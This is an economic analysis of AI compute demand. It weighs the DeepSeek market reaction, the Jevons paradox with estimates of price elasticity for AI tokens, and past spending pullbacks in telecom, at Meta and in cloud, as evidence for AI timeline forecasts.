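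Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as Taboga notes, and reached $115.8 billion in the quarter ending October 2026. These figures show that the drop in demand investors had feared didn't happen. They don't prove that DeepSeek increased demand for chips, because AI also improved in many other ways.

### Lower profits or less computing

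Some investors may have sold Nvidia's shares for a better reason. Axios argued within days that investors were reconsidering which companies would profit from AI but still expected record spending on data centers. Emanuel's case against Nvidia depended only partly on DeepSeek. Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were trying to develop rival chips, and he doubted that Nvidia could keep charging so much more than its chips cost to make.

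Nvidia's shares were trading at 56 times its annual earnings, so their price depended heavily on profits many years away. A standard formula shows how sensitive such a price can be:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − long-run growth rate)

If investors require a 10% return and expect a company's profits to grow by 6% a year, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 5.2%, its value falls by 17%, as much as Nvidia's did. They could lower that forecast without expecting anyone to build fewer data centers.

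Lower profits for Nvidia could even speed up AI. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $7,500 to make. If competition cuts the profit on each chip by 17%, the price falls to about $26,200. Nvidia's shareholders would lose money, but a lab with a fixed budget could buy almost 15% more chips.

The gains at Meta, Amazon and Apple fit this interpretation, since companies that use AI benefit when it gets cheaper, but the losses at Vistra and Vertiv don't fit it. A power company sells less electricity if there are fewer data centers, but it loses nothing when Nvidia earns less on each chip, so at least some investors must have expected less construction.

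A similar episode in July 2026 helps separate the two fears. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best American models. But Moonshot priced it much closer to its American rivals and didn't claim to have made AI dramatically cheaper. The main American share index fell 1.5%, the same as in January 2025, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%. The largest losses Taboga found were at competing Chinese labs, with Zhipu AI down 35% and MiniMax down 17%. This suggests that investors in 2025 reacted mainly to DeepSeek's claims about cost, and much less to the arrival of a strong Chinese competitor. Taboga warns that other news affected both episodes, including renewed conflict between the United States and Iran in 2026.

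The AI labs had more reason than Nvidia to worry about profits. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's large markup, not from R1 being more efficient. Cheap competitors later took a large share of the market, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American labs handled 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026. But the number of tokens those models processed there grew almost 40-fold over the same period.

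## The Jevons paradox and the demand for computing power

On the day Nvidia's shares crashed, Nadella wrote on social media, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that people would use far more AI as it became more efficient, according to Fortune (2025). That was fairly likely, since people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. It was much less certain that the extra use would require more chips, because each answer would now take less computing.

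### Jevons's argument about coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of cheap coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that burning coal more efficiently would lead Britain to use more of it. He called the common expectation that better engines and furnaces would stretch the supply "wholly a confusion of ideas."

Jevons's main example was the blast furnace, which turns ore into iron. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new investment. The price of iron falls, customers buy more, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the original ones saved. He conceded that this might not happen in every industry. But cheap iron also helped other industries grow, and those burned coal too.

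Scottish ironmakers cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds, yet their total coal use grew tenfold, so their output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Steam engines had a similar history. The earliest ones wasted so much heat that few people could afford to run them, so they burned hardly any coal in total. By Jevons's figures, engines became about ten times more efficient in the 90 years to 1859 and spread throughout British industry over the same period.

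Jevons left household fires out of his argument. They burned about a third of Britain's coal, and he thought most of the coal saved there would stay in the ground. A family with a better fireplace might keep the room a little warmer, but it wouldn't want ten times as much heat.

### Partial rebound and the full paradox

Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound. A driver whose new car needs half as much fuel per mile might drive 20% farther. The driver then saves 40% of the fuel instead of 50%, so the rebound cancels a fifth of the expected saving. In the full Jevons paradox, the driver would go more than twice as far, and the new car would burn more fuel in total than the old one did.

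The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose an AI service needs one unit of compute per task and sells at its cost, *c*. Better software then makes it *e* times more efficient, so a task needs only 1/*e* units of compute and the price falls to *c*/*e*. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, customers buy

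tasks = *A* × price^(−ε)

where *A* stands for everything besides the price that affects demand. When the price falls by a factor of *e*, the number of tasks grows by a factor of *e*^ε. Each task takes 1/*e* as much compute as before, so

compute used ∝ *e*^ε ÷ *e* = *e*^(ε − 1)

Compute use therefore rises if ε is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. The table shows the effect of a tenfold gain in efficiency.

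| Elasticity (ε) | Tasks | Compute used | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Falls to a tenth | None |
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | Halves | 45% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | No change | All of it |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | Doubles | More than all of it |

Customers' total spending on the service changes by the same factor as compute use. With an elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold efficiency gain halves the AI companies' revenue along with their need for chips.

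The formula assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving. If a tenfold gain lowers the price only fivefold, an elasticity of 1.3 no longer produces the paradox. Customers buy about eight times as many tasks, and compute use falls by 19%, though sellers might still spend their extra profit on chips for training new models. The formula also assumes that compute is the only cost, that demand doesn't affect chip prices, and that the service itself doesn't improve. None of these assumptions fits AI very well.

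Unlike better software, better chips make computing itself cheaper, so in this model they never reduce the amount of computing people do. If new chips do twice as many operations per dollar and the elasticity is 0.7, people do about 62% more computing but spend 19% less on it.

### Falling prices and growing use

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen rapidly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of several hundred models from OpenRouter and grouped the models by their scores on an index of eight benchmarks. It found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold within two years.

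Other ways of measuring prices show a much slower decline. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks prices by market tier and finds that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. A thousandfold fall in two years means halving every two and a half months. Much of the difference is probably because models within a tier also improve, so tier prices understate how far the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen. Prices of flagship models showed no clear trend, partly because models that reason at length cost about 31 times as much as others on average.

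Efficiency explains only part of these price declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also finds a break in May 2024, when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. A price cut that comes out of a seller's profits doesn't reduce the compute needed for each task, so any extra use it attracts raises demand for chips, even when the elasticity is well below 1.

Customers don't seem to have spent less per token as a result. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price they paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly flat during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Many of them moved to better models instead of buying the same ability for less. The token-weighted median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year.

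Token use grew about sixfold both on OpenRouter, in roughly a year, and in China, in roughly eight months. OpenRouter handled about 5 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025 and more than 31 trillion by late May 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). The paper also cites outside trackers that put China's use at about 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025 and 180 trillion in February 2026.

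Token counts are only a rough guide to compute. A token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model, and agents often reread text that the provider has already processed and stored, which also takes little computing. OpenRouter may also have grown partly by attracting customers who used to buy directly from the labs.

### Direct estimates of elasticity

To estimate an elasticity, researchers need to see prices change while everything else stays the same. Comparing cheap and expensive models doesn't isolate the effect of price, because the expensive ones are usually better. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2026) compared models using OpenRouter's own data and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That implies an elasticity of about 0.06, but the figure mostly reflects people's willingness to pay for quality. For example,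 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as a small, older Qwen model, yet customers used roughly 9,000 times as many of its tokens.

Several companies often host the same open model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues compared these hosts, which is a better comparison because differences in their sales can't come from differences in the model. The researchers used 32,539 daily observations and controlled for speed and for how much text each host accepts at once. Controlling only for these features and the date, they estimated an elasticity of 0.55. The estimate rose to 1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, also controls for lasting differences between hosts and day-to-day changes in each model's popularity.

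The researchers took this as evidence against the Jevons paradox, although it looks like weak support for it. When one host cuts its price, much of its new business comes from other hosts, which adds nothing to total use. Suppose two hosts sell 100 tokens each, and one cuts its price by 10%. It gains 11 tokens, of which 9 come from its rival. The host's own elasticity is about 1.1, but the market's total has grown by only 1% while the average price has fallen by about 5%, so the elasticity for the whole market is only about 0.2.

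Lisk (2026) estimated demand for whole AI products on OpenRouter over 27 weeks and found an average elasticity of 0.78. This figure also includes customers who switch between products, so the whole market's response should again be smaller.

| Estimate | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | About 0.06 |
| Demirer and colleagues, simplest version | Hosts of all open models | 0.55 |
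| Lisk | AI products | 0.78 |
| Demirer and colleagues, preferred version | Hosts of the same open model | 1.11 |

These estimates are too imprecise to predict much about the effect of large efficiency gains. The standard error of the preferred estimate is 0.22, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Even if this were the elasticity of the whole market, the effect of a tenfold gain in efficiency could range from halving compute use to more than tripling it.

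The data also leave out most of the market. Closed models handled 55% to 75% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, but their prices rarely change, so the method can't measure how their customers respond to price. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host itself, partly by price, which may make customers look more price-sensitive than they are. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) points out that scraped list prices may differ from what customers pay. Such errors can instead make demand look less price-sensitive.

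These are all short-run estimates. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, distinguishes them from the response to a lasting fall in prices, which could be much larger. A company doesn't redesign its customer service because tokens are 10% cheaper this week, but it might if they were 90% cheaper and seemed likely to stay that way. Demirer and colleagues accept that the paradox could still hold over several years. Nobody has measured the long-run elasticity, which matters most for decisions about data centers.

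### Cheaper AI or better AI

Use has soared while prices have fallen, but use also grows when models become able to do new things. In the demand formula, a lower price moves buyers along the same demand curve, while a better model raises *A* and shifts the whole curve. Total usage combines the two effects, so comparing it with prices can't replace an estimate of the elasticity.

Totals like OpenRouter's sixfold growth are little help in judging how much lower prices raised use, because the answer depends on which price decline is assumed. If the elasticity is 0.7 and prices fell about 32-fold a year, as they did for GPT-4's level of ability, cheaper AI alone would have raised use 11-fold. Everything else together must then have reduced demand, which is hard to believe. If prices fell only 1.9-fold, as in the economy tier, they explain a 1.6-fold rise, and the remaining fourfold growth came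 from better models, new customers and other causes.

Jevons's own example has the same weakness. If cheaper fuel alone had caused the tenfold rise in Scottish coal use, the elasticity of demand would have been about 3. But Britain was also building railways and iron ships, and a source that Jevons quotes attributes only "some part" of the growth in iron to cheaper smelting.

New model releases offer a partial test. Demirer and colleagues compared use of leading models in the 20 days before and after several releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. It took few customers from other models, and total use grew along with it.

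At face value, the better model replaced existing use and the cheap one created new use, as the Jevons paradox would require. But 20 days is too short for companies to build new products around a better model. The researchers also can't rule out a coincidence, such as a large new customer joining OpenRouter in the same week. Most releases didn't visibly change the growth of total use. One exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, another fast and cheap model.

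Lower prices may also change how people use AI for each task. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models token demand as the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens used per task, so the two elasticities add up. If a 1% price cut leads firms to run 0.5% more tasks and use 0.6% more tokens on each, the total elasticity is 1.1. Token use per task could plausibly rise because cheaper tokens let an agent check its work or try several approaches. The paper treats this change as a shift in the demand curve, but it could equally count as a slow response to price, since cheaper tokens cause it. Either way, studies of daily prices would mostly miss it.

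A rough calculation suggests that new demand has mattered more than the Jevons effect. If running AI becomes 3.5 times more efficient each year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimated for algorithms in general, the efficiency gains alone would raise compute use by 46% a year at an elasticity of 1.3. The compute that chip makers sell has been growing faster than that, at 2.5-fold a year. At an elasticity of 0.7, the same gains would reduce compute use by 31% a year, and other sources of demand would have to grow 3.6-fold a year to account for the growth in sales. So even if the paradox holds, the boom depends heavily on people finding more that they want AI to do.

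### When efficiency reduces use

Efficiency reduces use most clearly when people already have nearly as much of something as they want. Efficient light bulbs should cut the electricity a household uses for lighting by about 80%. People leave them on longer, but this cancels only 5% to 12% of the saving, so electricity use for lighting still falls by at least 70%. That corresponds to an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.25 in the formula.

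Some uses of AI may already be close to this point. Translation on OpenRouter is cheap but accounts for few tokens, and Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a possible sign that AI already handles it well enough. A company won't translate a contract twice just because the price has halved. It might translate old files it would otherwise have ignored, but it would eventually run out of those too.

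Costs other than computing can limit the rebound even when people want much more AI. Suppose an AI system drafts a document, a lawyer checks it, and computing makes up 30% of the total cost. A tenfold gain in computing efficiency lowers the total by only 27%. If the elasticity is 1.3, customers order about 50% more documents, and compute use falls by 85%. Compute use would rise only if the elasticity exceeded 7.

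*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which considers the use of AI to evaluate work inside organizations, points to the costs of integrating AI and reviewing its output. Legal limits and a lack of trust in the results can also hold back use. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds the cost of mistakes. When an agent signs a contract or moves money, the expected loss from an error may far exceed the cost of computing, and faster chips don't reduce that loss. More reliable models could, especially if they took over most of the checking. Computing would then make up a larger share of the total cost, and demand for it would respond more strongly to gains in efficiency.

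A chip shortage like the one in 2026 can also hide the effect of efficiency gains on demand. If those gains had reduced the demand for compute by 10%, waiting lists would have shortened first, and every chip would still have been busy. The rise in chip rents that year shows that demand was outgrowing supply, but not that efficiency was responsible.

Economists have long disagreed about how far to trust Jevons's argument. John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's reasoning on coal "over-strained and exaggerated", as *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) calls the idea that demand for AI will grow enough for the argument to hold "at best, questionable", while noting its appeal to the heads of large technology companies. Epoch AI, by contrast, expects algorithmic progress to increase both spending on AI compute and its share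 of the economy.

These positions can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of demand. The short-run estimates give skeptics good reason to doubt that demand for existing AI services is elastic enough for the Jevons paradox to apply. Epoch AI's case is strongest for efficiency gains that labs can use to build more capable models, which attract new demand that no one can measure from today's prices. Companies planning data centers for 2028 are mostly betting on that new demand.

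### Fewer chips without later AI

In the formula, chip sales can fall without AI progress slowing, although the DeepSeek episode led many people to equate the two. When efficiency improves by a factor of *e* and the elasticity is ε, compute use changes by a factor of *e*^(ε − 1), but the amount of AI work that people get changes by *e*^ε. With a tenfold gain and an elasticity of 0.7, Nvidia might lose half its sales while people got five times as much work from AI. An investor in Nvidia therefore needs to know whether the elasticity is above 1, although the amount of AI work grows as long as it is above zero.

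In the same way, a lab with better algorithms can cut its training compute and still have more effective compute. But AI forecasts already assume that algorithms will keep improving. If efficiency kept growing 3.5-fold a year and labs let training compute grow only twofold, effective compute would grow sevenfold a year instead of the recent 17-fold, and advanced AI would arrive later than forecast. For the forecast to hold, efficiency would have to grow about 8.5-fold a year. So a forecaster should ask whether efficiency has exceeded expectations by enough to make up for the missing chips.

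The length of the cut also matters. Suppose efficiency unexpectedly improves tenfold, labs halve their training compute, and then efficiency and training compute both resume their old growth rates. Effective compute is then five times higher than forecast, which puts AI about seven months ahead of schedule. But if the growth rate of effective compute also halves from then on, the lead disappears after about 14 months, and progress falls further and further behind the forecast after that.

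Further efficiency gains probably depend on continued spending too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past algorithmic advances, which found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that it may be hard to keep software improving quickly without training larger models. If so, labs that responded to one breakthrough by buying fewer chips might have to wait longer for the next.

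Efficiency can also improve a lot without bringing more advanced AI any closer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a yearly fall of about threefold for 2012 to 2023. The new estimate applies to abilities that somebody has already achieved, and later developers can learn from published methods and from the leading models' answers. The compute needed to build the first model with a new ability may have fallen much more slowly.

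Cheap imitation could delay advanced AI by reducing the leading labs' income. If a lab spends $10 billion on a model and rivals match it within months for a small fraction of that, investors may hesitate to fund the next one. Efficiency would then reduce spending at the companies that train the most advanced models. This is probably the strongest reason to worry about spending cuts caused by efficiency, and it depends on how long a new model stays ahead of its imitators.

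A cut in data-center spending caused by efficiency gains would be easy to mistake for a loss of interest in AI. Chip orders and rents would fall in both cases, and if demand were inelastic, AI companies' revenue would fall too. The amount of work people give to AI would better distinguish the two, because it should keep growing after an efficiency gain but stall or shrink if customers were giving up on AI. Falling revenue alongside rapidly growing use would be bad for chip makers and their lenders, but only weak evidence that advanced AI would arrive later.

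## What genuine spending pullbacks have looked like

Spending on digital infrastructure has fallen before. American telecom investment halved after 2000, the largest cloud companies' spending slipped in early 2019, and Meta spent 12% less in 2023 than in 2022. Microsoft's dropped leases, the DeepSeek sell-off and CoreWeave's debt trouble each looked like the possible start of a fall in AI spending, but none had led to one by December 2026. The earlier declines give some idea of which warning signs accompany a real fall and how early they appear.

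### The telecom crash after 2000

American broadband providers more than doubled their yearly capital spending between 1996 and 2000, from $55 billion to $118 billion. Spending then fell 6% in 2001, 35% in 2002 and 21% in 2003, when it reached $57 billion, according to USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024). In 2023 it was $94.7 billion, still below its 2000 level even without adjusting for inflation.

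Telecom companies had built for traffic that didn't come. According to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, executives said internet traffic was doubling every three or four months when it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic grows about 65,000-fold if it doubles every three months, compared with 16-fold if it doubles every year.

Many planners also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet accounted for only 10% of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Voice calls accounted for 45% and were growing 10% a year. Private data lines made up the other 45% and were growing 40% a year. At those rates, total demand in four years would be

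0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4 times its starting level

This matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth. Over the same four years, carriers increased their fiber mileage fivefold, and new equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Even if the network had been full in 1997, by the end of 2001 it could have carried 125 times the actual demand. Demand that doubled every year would have taken seven years to fill it.

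Estimates of how much fiber was in use vary enormously. The investor Tunguz (2025) says networks used less than 0.002% of their available capacity. Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, puts fiber use at 2.7% in 2002, and a 2004 Wired article gives about 11%. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* explains that some analysts counted fibers with no equipment attached, while others measured average traffic or empty equipment slots. Carriers also lay spare fiber on purpose, because adding it later would mean digging again, so unused fiber was weak evidence of a glut.

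Prices were better evidence. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reported that by April 2002 the price of capacity between major American and European cities had fallen about 70% a year for three years and was at or below cost. Light Reading reported that a standard line between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in early 2000 and $200,000 two years later. Prices had therefore begun to fall steeply while investment was still rising. Better equipment would have lowered prices anyway, so the more worrying sign was that carriers were selling at or below cost.

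Equipment makers had kept sales high by lending to their customers. Lucent extended $8.1 billion of credit in all, according to InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. Nortel had $4.1 billion of customer-financing commitments at the end of 2000, some of them to very weak borrowers. NETtel, a carrier to which Nortel had extended $150 million of credit, went bankrupt that October, and the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001). Tunguz estimates that equipment makers failed to collect between 33% and 80% of their loans.

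Telecom companies lost access to credit very quickly. In February 2001, Nortel and the fiber maker Corning gave weaker forecasts, while Lucent was in tense talks with its banks over $4.5 billion of new credit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nortel, Corning Plunge on Outlook*. Tunguz writes that small local carriers could raise billions in January and nothing by April. Nortel then reported a very large drop in equipment purchases in the second quarter and blamed it on investors cutting off its customers, according to InternetNews' *Nortel 2Q Loss Expected to Reach $1.5 Billion* (2001). More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, Communications of the ACM reports. A large drop in annual investment became visible about a year after the suppliers' warnings.

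Growth in internet use slowed only slightly during the telecom downturn. Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World* estimates that monthly traffic on American backbones grew about sevenfold between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003, compared with eight- or ninefold in the previous three years. The number of broadband lines rose from 7.1 million to about 27 million. In 2002, telecom companies' investment fell 35%, but their revenue from customers fell only 2.7%.

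Investors and lenders bore the losses, and the network stayed in use. A transatlantic cable that 360networks built for $850 million later sold for $18 million. Carriers laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade, and American installations in 2011 were the highest since 2000. Investment halved, but this did little to slow the internet because so much capacity was unused.

### Meta's cuts of 2022 and 2023

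Meta's cut was much smaller, and the company reversed it within a year. In October 2022, Meta planned to spend more in 2023 than in 2022, with almost all of the increase going to AI capacity (Meta, 2022). But its advertising revenue was falling, and its shares lost 64% of their value in 2022. It laid off about 11,000 employees that November.

The first sign that data centers were affected came in December, when the trade publication DCD reported that Meta had cancelled an expansion in Odense, Denmark, and was reworking some of its 11 projects under development. Meta also paused projects in Texas, Alabama and Idaho, although it had earlier said that its cost cutting wouldn't affect data centers. It lowered its spending guidance two months later.

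| Date | Meta's guidance for 2023 |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $34–39 billion |
| Before the February results | $34–37 billion |
| February 2023 | $30–33 billion |
| July 2023 | $27–30 billion |
| October 2023 | $27–29 billion |
| Actual spending | $28.1 billion |

Meta spent 23% less than the midpoint of its first forecast. In its February results, Meta (2023) also reported a $1.34 billion charge for data-center assets it had abandoned. It reversed $224 million of that charge during 2023.

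Meta said it was switching to a new kind of data center that could handle both AI and its ordinary services. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said the new buildings would be cheaper and faster to build, and that Meta could start with a smaller site and expand later. DCD couldn't tell how much of the saving came from the design and how much from building less. When Meta (2023) cut its forecast again in July, it cited both savings on non-AI servers and late deliveries that had pushed some spending into 2024.

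Meta also left several American leases after cancelling a $4 billion program for the metaverse, its virtual-worlds project, and blamed delays in getting power and buildings. TD Cowen's analysts recalled this when they reported on Microsoft's leases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* (2025).

Meta's cut was partly a response to weak demand for advertising and the metaverse, not AI. A shortage of credit played no part, as Meta had sold $9.9 billion of bonds in 2022 and held $40.7 billion in cash and securities. Shareholders wanted Meta to spend less, which it could easily do. On the day it lowered its guidance in February, it also authorized another $40 billion of share buybacks, and its shares jumped 20%.

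OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Meta was cancelling projects. By October 2023, Meta (2023) was planning to spend $30–35 billion in 2024. In February, Meta (2024) raised the top of that range to $37 billion because it expected to need more AI capacity. In October 2025, Meta (2025) said its need for compute had again grown faster than it expected. Its guidance for 2026 is about five times what it spent in 2023.

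Meta's spending cut is a poor precedent for an AI slowdown because worldwide sales of AI compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023, while Meta, one of the largest buyers of data centers, was spending less.

### The cloud pause of 2019

The first signs of the 2019 pause came from Intel. It made about 99% of the main processors in servers, and its data-center revenue grew 9% in the last quarter of 2018, down from 26% the quarter before (Fortune, 2019). Days later, Nvidia cut its quarterly revenue forecast from $2.7 billion to $2.2 billion, according to *Nvidia Shares Just Lost 14%. Wall Street Analysts Try to Explain Why* (Pressman, 2019). Nvidia still sold mostly to gamers, so this was weaker evidence about cloud spending. In April, Intel predicted its first annual fall in data-center revenue in a decade, according to *Chipzilla feels pain of falling data centre demand* (TechCentral, 2019).

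Capital spending by the 20 largest cloud and internet companies was just over $26 billion in the first quarter of 2019. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Capex Takes a Breather in Q1* (2019) reports that this was 2% less than a year earlier, excluding the $2.4 billion Google spent on a Manhattan property in early 2018. Including that purchase, the drop was about 10%. Spending rose at ten of the companies and fell at the other ten.

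Capital spending by hyperscale operators was again 2% lower than a year earlier in the second quarter of 2019. The main cause was a 37% cut by Chinese companies including Alibaba and Tencent, according to Synergy Research Group's *A Steep Q2 Decline in China Prevents Hyperscale Operator Capex Growth* (2019). Total spending still rose from $26 billion in the first quarter to more than $28 billion in the second.

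Equipment purchases fell much more than total spending. Sales of public-cloud hardware fell 15.1% year over year to $9.4 billion in the second quarter of 2019, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Data Storage ASEAN (2019). IDC also changed its 2019 forecast for all cloud hardware sales from growth to a 2.1% decline. Capital spending can therefore stay steady while server orders drop sharply, so a forecaster interested in compute would have learned more from the hardware figures.

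An analyst quoted in I-Connect007's *Server Market Revenue Grew at the Slowest Pace in Eight Quarters* (2019) said cloud companies were slowing spending to "digest excess infrastructure capacity". He expected growth to resume by late 2019. In CRN's *Large-Scale Data Center Spending Pauses In Q1 2019* (2019), Synergy's analyst also predicted a recovery within the year and noted that first-quarter spending was still 56% higher than two years earlier. Wells Fargo's analysts likewise explained Amazon's 2025 leasing pause as digestion.

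Customers may also pause spending while they wait for a better product. The Next Platform (2019) reports that Intel's data-center revenue fell 0.4% in early 2012 as buyers waited for a delayed chip. A weak quarter for Nvidia between two generations of chips could have the same cause.

The 2019 pause did not obviously slow AI progress. AI used only a small part of the cloud's servers at the time, and the compute used to train leading models grew quickly in the following years. A similar fall in spending would matter more now that AI is the main reason for building data centers. Spending is also much higher now. The 20 companies spent $116 billion in the year to March 2019, little more than half of what four companies spent in the third quarter of 2026.

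### How 2025 and late 2026 compare

| | Telecoms, 2001–03 | Meta, 2022–23 | Cloud, 2019 | AI, 2025 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly spending | 52% over three years | 12% | 2% in each of two quarters | None | None |
| Several companies cut plans at once | Yes | No | Partly: ten of 20 spent less | No | No |
| Price of capacity fell | Yes, to cost or below | No clear sign | Unclear | Unclear | No, chip rents rose |
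| Suppliers cut forecasts | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Credit closed | Yes | No | No | No, apart from a brief scare | Partly, for neoclouds |

Microsoft's retreat from leasing in 2025 resembled Meta's cut more than the telecom crash, because one company had changed its plans and its rivals took over some of the capacity it gave up. The price of capacity is the hardest feature to judge, because newer chips were reducing the value of older ones anyway. The hyperscalers' rising guidance and Nvidia's growing sales were clearer evidence that total spending was not falling.

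Late 2026 looks more like the telecom boom shortly before its end. Weak borrowers pay very high interest, and suppliers are again helping to finance their customers. Tunguz put Nvidia's support for its customers at $110 billion in 2025, about as much as Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Some of that support is investment in customers' shares, which can lose value but, unlike Lucent's loans, doesn't have to be repaid.

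The most important difference between the telecom crash and the AI buildout is how much capacity is idle. Telecom prices had been falling for years before investment collapsed, whereas chip rental prices were rising in 2026 and few finished data centers were empty. Microsoft was the only hyperscaler to lower its 2026 guidance, and it did so because of an accounting change and late deliveries. These facts make a collapse on the scale of the telecom crash unlikely in the next few months, but they are weaker evidence about 2028, when much of the capacity now under construction will be open.

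A cut like Meta's can come with less warning. In late October 2026, worries about the cost of AI helped wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Meta is also showing strain similar to 2022. Its operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 20%, the same as in the last quarter of 2022, though one-off costs reduced both figures. But Meta's revenue was shrinking in 2022 and growing quickly in 2026, which makes it easier for the company to resist shareholders who want it to spend less.

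### Limits of the comparison

This section covers only three pullbacks, two of them small. All three were chosen because spending fell, so they can't show how often the same warning signs appear without a fall in spending. In 2019 and at Meta, spending fell without a credit crisis, so available credit is little protection against a modest cut. Only the telecom crash combined all four warning signs, and one example can't show that every large fall must look the same.

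The telecom analogy also has weaknesses. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* explains that the telecom crash was so severe partly because the losses fell on lenders, while investors in internet companies had mostly lost money on shares. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note from June, notes that companies were paying for AI data centers mostly from operating cash flow, not debt. That difference from telecom had narrowed by October, as the hyperscalers' free cash flow shrank.

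Technical progress could still create a glut of AI compute, as it did with fiber. The amount of data a single fiber could carry grew about 3.2-fold a year between 1997 and 2001. AI chips' performance per dollar has recently improved only about 1.5-fold a year, but algorithms have improved by an estimated 3.5-fold a year. Better algorithms can run on chips already installed, just as new equipment increased the capacity of fiber already in the ground. So far, demand for AI has grown fast enough to absorb these gains.

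Chips also age much faster than fiber, but this matters less while compute is growing quickly. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, the newest year's chips make up 60% of it, and chips more than six years old make up less than 1%. If spending on chips then halved within a year, and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the total would still grow by about 45% the following year, instead of 150%. Even a fall in spending as large as the telecom crash would slow the growth of compute without reversing it.

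A long halt in buying would be much worse for AI than it was for the internet. Carriers could go years without laying much fiber because the old fiber still worked and could carry much more traffic. Google expects its servers to last six years, so if companies stopped buying chips in 2027, they would have to retire most of their compute by the early 2030s. AI developers would feel the effects long before then, because they had almost no spare capacity in late 2026.

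## How much a signal should change a timeline forecast

If two of the largest cloud companies cut their spending plans, someone who expects advanced AI in 2031 would have to decide how far to move that date. That depends on how likely a lasting slowdown in compute growth is, given the news, and how long such a slowdown would delay advanced AI. People often overestimate the likelihood of a slowdown because they overlook false alarms. A signal that nearly always precedes a crash may also appear in half of all ordinary years.

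### From the news to a probability

This example uses invented numbers. A forecaster sees a 10% chance that a pullback will begin within a year, meaning a fall in AI spending deep and long enough to slow the growth of compute for several years. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and news changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the news in a pullback year divided by the chance of seeing it in any other year. Say analysts report cancelled leases in 90% of pullback years and, because large tenants routinely drop sites, in 50% of other years. The ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, which raises the odds of a pullback from 1:9 to 1.8:9, or from a probability of 10% to about 17%.

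Guidance cuts at two hyperscalers would be much stronger evidence. If they happen in 60% of pullback years and only 5% of other years, the likelihood ratio is 12, which raises the probability of a pullback from 10% to about 57%.

| News | Pullback years | Other years | Ratio | Probability if it appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease report | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 17% | 2% |
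| Two guidance cuts | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 4% |

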